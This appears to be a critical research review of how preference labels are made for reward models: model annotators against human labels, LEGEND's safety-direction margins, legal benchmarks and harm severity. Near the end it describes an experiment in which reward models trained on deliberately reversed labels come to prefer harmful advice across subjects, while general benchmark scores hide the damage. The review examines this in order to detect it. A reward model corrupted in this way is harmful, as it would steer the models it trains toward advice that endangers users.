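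On helpful data, weights beat the cut-off by 12.1 points for Qwen but by only 2.6 for OPT. The weighting alone is unlikely to explain the 12.1-point gain, especially as the results are sensitive to details that ought not to matter much. Afzali and colleagues also tried a steeper weight, min(d, 1), which averaged 68.4% across the three Qwen experiments, and a gentler one, min(0.2d, 1), which averaged 70.1%. The original formula lies between them over most of its range, but it averaged 72.7%. There may be a narrow best range for the weights, or the results may vary by several points from run to run.

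The weighted method generally helped larger policy models less. On Reddit summaries, it beat human labels for the full dataset by 5.3 points with OPT-1.3B and 1.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. On the combined harmless and helpful data, it beat human labels for the same pairs by 9.9 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.8 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the annotator's labels did slightly better without weights. Across three datasets, two large policy models and three variants of DPO, the average lead was 3.3 points. The paper gives this as 5%, which is the relative improvement.

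### Does it beat human labels?

The paper's boldest claim is that an annotator trained on 20% of the human labels leads to a better policy model than the full set of human labels does. The claim is based on scores of 70.3% and 69.7%, a difference of 0.6 points between single runs. The evidence for 30% is stronger, since the weighted method beat the full human labels in seven of eight comparisons.

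The paper reports inconsistent human baselines, which is part of the difficulty. In the experiment with cut-offs on the combined data, human labels have a win rate of 64.4% for OPT-1.3B and 61.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Another table, for what appears to be the same set-up, gives 71.5% and 71.1%. These differences of about 7 and 9 points are larger than most of the reported gains. Compared with the higher baselines, the weighted method is 1.6 points behind human labels for OPT and 4.1 points ahead for Qwen.

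Afzali and colleagues say that they ran each experiment once because of the cost. In an appendix, they report standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 5 points, from scoring each trained model on three separate parts of the test set. These measure how much the result depends on the test prompts, but not how much it would vary if the model were retrained.

The win rate also compares models trained on human labels and models trained on the annotator's labels against different starting models. Before DPO, each policy model goes through supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and the labels determine which answers those are. If the annotator's choices produce a worse starting model, the model trained on its labels will have a higher win rate even if the two final models are equally good.

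The appendix compares the final models directly, which avoids this problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model scored the weighted method's answer higher than the human-label model's on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets, with the clearest leads on helpfulness and summaries. This is better evidence than the win rates, but it still comes from one run per dataset with a reward model as the judge.

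A reward model may share the annotator's preferences. In one example from Tao and Li, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. People preferred an answer that asked for clarification, while the annotator and the reward model both preferred one that listed kale and broccoli. If both models favour direct answers more than people do, the reward model's scores will show an improvement from using the annotator that people might not see.

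Afzali and colleagues respond with a second evaluation that uses GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over 18 comparisons, the win rate was 70.6% with confidence weights and 66.3% with human labels. According to the paper, GPT-4 compared each model with its starting version, but the printed prompt compares the model's answer with a data field called "chosen". If that field holds the dataset's own chosen answer, every model was compared with the same answers, and this evaluation also avoids a baseline that changes from model to model. People did not judge the policy models' answers in either paper, so whether users would prefer them is unknown.

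Neither paper trained a new reward model on the annotator's labels either. Tao and Li mention that Burns and colleagues trained reward models on a weaker model's labels and found them noticeably less accurate than those trained on human labels. Tao and Li object that accuracy is a questionable measure when the human test labels are so noisy. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't show whether the good results with DPO would carry over to reward models.

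### When the annotator meets new answers

Afzali and colleagues also used the annotator during training to judge the policy model's new answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on the combined data, the win rate was only 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when an existing reward model did the judging. Both judges had about half a billion parameters, so the annotator's size can't be the main problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the policy model's new answers and those in the annotator's training data.

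For comparison, the paper reports a win rate of 61.3% for the ordinary method, where the annotator labels existing pairs. This may be a copying error, because the main results give 73.3% for the same model and 61.3% for OPT-13B. If so, the drop on new answers is much larger than the paper suggests. Either way, an annotator good enough to label an existing dataset may not be good enough to serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning.

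The mix of human labels also matters. When 80% of them concerned helpfulness, the policy model's harmlessness win rate was 4.4 points lower than with an even mix. In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled harmful answers as chosen. As the share of these labels rose from 5% to 20%, the harmlessness win rate fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weights and from 70.1% to 62.2% without them. Weights seem to reduce the drop, but the annotator can make wrong predictions with high confidence if the mislabelling follows a pattern.

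### Human checks at a larger scale

Liu and colleagues combined human and model labels to build much larger reward-model training sets. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds.

In each round, annotators checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They used search engines, code execution and other language models, but made the final decision themselves. A group of strong language models labelled many more pairs, using prompts that included similar pairs people had already checked. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong to label in the next round.

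The second stage used no human annotators. A pair could keep its existing label if that label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, and language models judged the remaining pairs. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a further check on the labels.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On a test of picking harmless answers from several candidates, the new model scored 82.8% and GPT-4o scored 68.2%. But on the safety part of RewardBench 2, it did no better than an older model from the same company (96.7% compared with 96.9%). Liu and colleagues trained the new model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and no margins, so better labels can improve a reward model by far more than margins have so far.

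In the first round of their experiments, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for human filtering. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points, so a limited number of human labels can make machine labels more useful.

How people annotated mattered even more. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Guidelines written for each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with external tools raised it to 74.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and Liu and colleagues had found differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement may only reflect which pairs were used. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF worked in much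 the same unaided way, so their labels are a fairly low standard for a small annotator to match.

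## Does the method work outside harmlessness, and where does it break?

LEGEND's safety direction comes from questions that differ a lot from those in the datasets it labels. Feng and colleagues sorted the questions by hand into seven kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | AdvBench (source of the direction) | HH-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software and security flaws | 34% | 1% | 2% |
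| False information | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Fraud | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Prejudice and offensive language | 3% | 32% | 28% |
| Other illegal activities | 37% | 42% | 46% |
| Other inappropriate content | 2% | 14% | 17% |

If we add up the smaller share in each row, AdvBench overlaps with each of the other two datasets by only about half. Most of that overlap is in "other illegal activities", a category so broad that the datasets could still differ greatly within it.

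Reward models trained with LEGEND's margins gained 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 1.6 on Safe-RLHF. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that different kinds of harm look similar in the hidden states, so one direction can represent them all. But the average could rise even if the margins were good for questions about crime and almost random for insults. The paper doesn't report accuracy by kind of harm, and even the average gain may not come from what the direction measures.

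Breaking down the existing results by topic wouldn't help much. The HH-RLHF category percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs in the 662-pair test set, which implies that 209 pairs are about prejudice and only 7 are about malicious software. Even on the 209 pairs, accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than most of the gains.

A better test would be to compute a separate direction for each kind of harm and compare them. Before scaling, the safety direction is a weighted average,

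$$v = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

where v_k is the average difference between harmless and harmful answers for harm k, and p_k is that harm's share of the questions. AdvBench has 175 questions about malicious software and 15 about prejudice. Suppose these two harms had directions 60 degrees apart and were the only ones in the data. The combined direction would register almost all of a difference in the first harm but only 56% of an equally large difference in the second. Giving both harms equal weight would raise the second figure to 87% and lower the first to the same value. This correction takes almost no computing time, though 15 questions give a noisy average.

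### Truthfulness and helpfulness

Feng and colleagues suggest extending LEGEND to fairness, truthfulness and helpfulness. They see the main obstacle as a lack of templates that reliably produce good and bad answers. Each new quality would also have to vary along a single direction, with middling answers in the middle, and checking this would require human-graded pairs.

Truthfulness meets the first condition fairly well. True and false answers to a factual question can have nearly the same wording, which avoids the problem with stock refusals. Researchers have also found directions for truthfulness, but a direction that separates true from false doesn't necessarily measure how serious an error is. It might score the wrong dose of a medicine the same as the wrong date for a battle, though only the wrong dose is dangerous.

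The annotator also has to recognise the error. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give an example in which someone has $11,000 of credit-card debt at 22% interest and a new employer that matches pension contributions. The bad answer recommends delaying pension contributions because a month's interest supposedly exceeds a year's matching contributions. The interest is about $200 a month, while the match is worth several thousand dollars a year. The bad answer sounds as sensible as the correct one, so an annotator that can't spot the mistake has little basis for a large margin.

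The method is harder to apply to helpfulness. An answer can be unhelpful because it is irrelevant, incomplete or rude, and a direction built from one of these faults would mainly measure that fault. Girrbach and colleagues' contrast between stronger and weaker models covers more of these faults, but it worked better for picking the better of two answers than for ranking many.

Helpfulness can also conflict with harmlessness, which is a reason to give each its own margin. Ji and colleagues collected separate judgements of the two qualities as well as overall verdicts, and trained an Alpaca-tuned Llama 3 model on each kind of label. The model trained on separate judgements beat the original model in 92.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 87.8% on helpfulness, compared with 86.8% and 82.5% for the model trained on overall verdicts. The training algorithms also differed, so the labels may not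 explain the whole difference.

### Legal answers

In an expert field, even deciding which answer is better can take a lot of work. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,331 preference pairs from 41 legal tasks, such as reciting a statute or drafting an indictment. The tasks mainly concern Chinese law. About 30 language models wrote the answers, and annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics listing the points a good answer should contain.

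Fixed rules scored answers to tasks with easily checked results. For example, a predicted prison sentence starts with 100 points and loses one for each month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the other answers against the rubrics. The researchers selected pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 10% higher than the rejected one and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the benchmark includes only the pairs where the student agreed with the automatic preference.

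The score differences could serve as margins, though Huang and colleagues use them only to select pairs. If the actual sentence was 36 months, predictions of 30 and 60 months would score 94 and 76, giving a margin of 18. Even this simple scale involves a judgement, because it penalises a six-month error equally whether the sentence is one year or ten.

In one example, the question is what the authority should do about a company that hasn't paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric requires a written demand, a surcharge of 3% a day that can't exceed the original fine, and an application to the court within three months. Both answers sound competent, but the chosen one gives the correct rate and limit, while the rejected one mentions only a surcharge at some specified proportion. The requirements for a complete legal answer change from question to question, so a single direction is unlikely to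 capture them.

The human checks took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair in the final benchmark, while Feng and colleagues' experts spent just over a minute on each pair. At the same hourly pay, a legal pair would cost about $4 instead of 20 cents. In a second, blind check of 5% of the pairs, the human annotators agreed 79% of the time, or 84% without ties. Agreement on harmlessness in *BeaverTails* was much lower, at 61%, but part of the difference must come from selecting pairs with clear score gaps.

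Specialised legal training doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good annotator. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, picked the better answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 39,000 legal pairs labelled with GPT-5.2's scores. The table compares these reward models with the original models, which were only prompted.

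| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to compare the answers | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained to give each answer a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write a verdict | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Qwen2.5 gained 5 to 7 points from legal training, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that such training brings limited and inconsistent gains is too pessimistic for that model, though fair for Qwen3. Reference answers helped both models without any training. Feng and colleagues didn't test reference answers with LEGEND, but one could add the reference answer to the prompt before the annotator reads each response.

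Rubrics that the judging models wrote were less useful. They made little difference to most of the five models tested and lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect these rubrics were too general, listing criteria such as clarity instead of the relevant legal points.

### One margin for many kinds of harm

Harmlessness itself may be too varied for a single scale. Most of PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm categories overlap little, though economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Some categories also lack one of the three severity levels, such as copyright infringement, which has no severe level, and human trafficking, which has no minor one.

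A single margin can obscure a trade-off between two harms. Suppose one answer about the wasp nest gives out a neighbour's private phone number, a minor privacy harm, and another recommends petrol, a moderate physical harm. If minor harm counts as 1 and moderate harm as 2, choosing the first answer reduces physical harm by 2 but increases privacy harm by 1, for a net margin of 1. Recommending a pest controller would also have a margin of 1 over recommending a broom if the broom causes minor physical harm and the pest controller causes none.

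The margins are equal, but only the first pair trains the reward model to prefer an answer that violates someone's privacy. A developer who gives privacy three times as much weight would get a margin of −1 for that pair, reversing the preference. That calculation requires separate harm labels, not just the combined margin.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that views of harm can change and say that their framework can quickly correct the margins. Rerunning the annotator is quick, but LEGEND has no separate setting for each kind of harm, so someone would first have to change the questions or answers used to compute the direction.

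PKU's severity levels also depend on judgement. Under its definitions, serious violence against one person counts as moderate even if the person dies, while a leak of millions of health records can be severe. Others could reasonably rank these cases the other way round, but the definitions are written down, so people can dispute them.

Severity levels are also difficult to predict. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on severity labels separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy. It identified 85% of moderate cases and 64% of severe ones, but only 47% of minor ones.

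A practitioner could use these labels to test LEGEND directly. They could take pairs of answers to the same question, in the same harm category but with different severity levels, and check how often LEGEND's projection puts the less severe answer on the safer side. Results for each category would show which harms the direction measures well.

### Finding reversed labels

LEGEND does not correct wrong human preferences, such as the one in the pair about the senator's home address. The keyword review that Feng and colleagues propose would miss that pair, because it targets pairs with large margins and this pair's margin was 0.0.

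The raw margins offer a better way to search for reversed labels. A practitioner could mix the 100 pairs with the most negative projections with 100 pairs near the middle, hide which answers are marked chosen, and ask someone to pick the safer answer in each. At 20 cents a pair, this would cost $40. If the first group contains many more reversed labels, negative projections are useful for finding them. If both groups contain about the same number, the negative values probably reflect the annotator model's errors.

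### Testing for refusal wording

To test whether the safety direction measures refusal more than harm, a practitioner needs pairs in which neither answer refuses. Puri and Prakash's pairs suit this test. In one, a two-year-old has had her first seizure with a fever. Both answers identify a febrile seizure, but one advises against going to hospital unless it happens again, while the other recommends seeing a doctor that day to rule out serious causes such as meningitis.

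Puri and Prakash matched the answers for length and cautious wording. By design, half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and half leave out something the user needs to do. A practitioner could run LEGEND's annotator on such pairs and count how often the sound answer has the higher projection. A result near 50% would mean the direction can't detect this kind of harm without a refusal. A model of similar size can do the task, since an 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred the sound answer in all 799 test pairs. But that model had learned from millions of preference pairs, while LEGEND's annotator has had no preference training.

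Another check is to add refusal wording to a harmful answer, such as "I can't recommend this, but petrol works quickly", and compare its projection with that of the advice to call a pest controller. If the petrol answer has the higher projection, the annotator is responding to the wording. Estimating how often this happens would require many such pairs.

### Errors that spread to other subjects

A reward model can also carry mistakes from one subject into others. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, reversing every label so that the harmful answer was always the chosen one. The labels did not come from a margin annotator, and the training loss had no margin.

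As a control, they trained a model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was chosen. They then tested the models on new pairs covering eight subjects and on broader questions such as what to do when bored. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer.

| Test questions | Original model | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
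|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| All eight subjects | 0 | 10 | 88 | 98 |
| Broader questions | 1 | 0 | 17 | 37 |

The preference for harmful advice clearly spread after financial training, though the paper gives the overall figure as 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in another. The preference was weaker on the broader questions, where the models still usually preferred the sound answer. The Qwen-based reward model gave similar results on the eight subjects.

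The problem was much less visible on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Its safety accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, respectively. Someone who saw only these scores would think the reward model had become somewhat worse and would miss that it usually prefers harmful advice.

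In the politeness control, training cut the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 points to 3, even though the model still preferred the sound answer in about 90% of pairs. Anyone who uses score differences as margins, as in reward ensembles, should therefore recheck the scale of those differences after any fine-tuning.

Puri and Prakash reversed all 1,000 labels, which is more extreme than real labelling errors are likely to be, and didn't test datasets with only some labels reversed. They ran almost every configuration once, used two reward models from the same developer, and didn't train a policy model with the altered reward models. The experiment shows that consistent errors in one subject can spread, but not how many errors this takes.

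LEGEND can't reverse a preference, so its margins alone can't create labels like these. The risk is greater when an annotator also decides which answer is better and makes the same kind of mistake throughout a narrow dataset. A practitioner can check for this by testing the reward model on subjects that the training data doesn't cover, both before and after fine-tuning. The tests should include pairs in which neither answer refuses, and record score gaps as well as accuracy. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, 100 pairs per subject were easily enough to reveal the problem.
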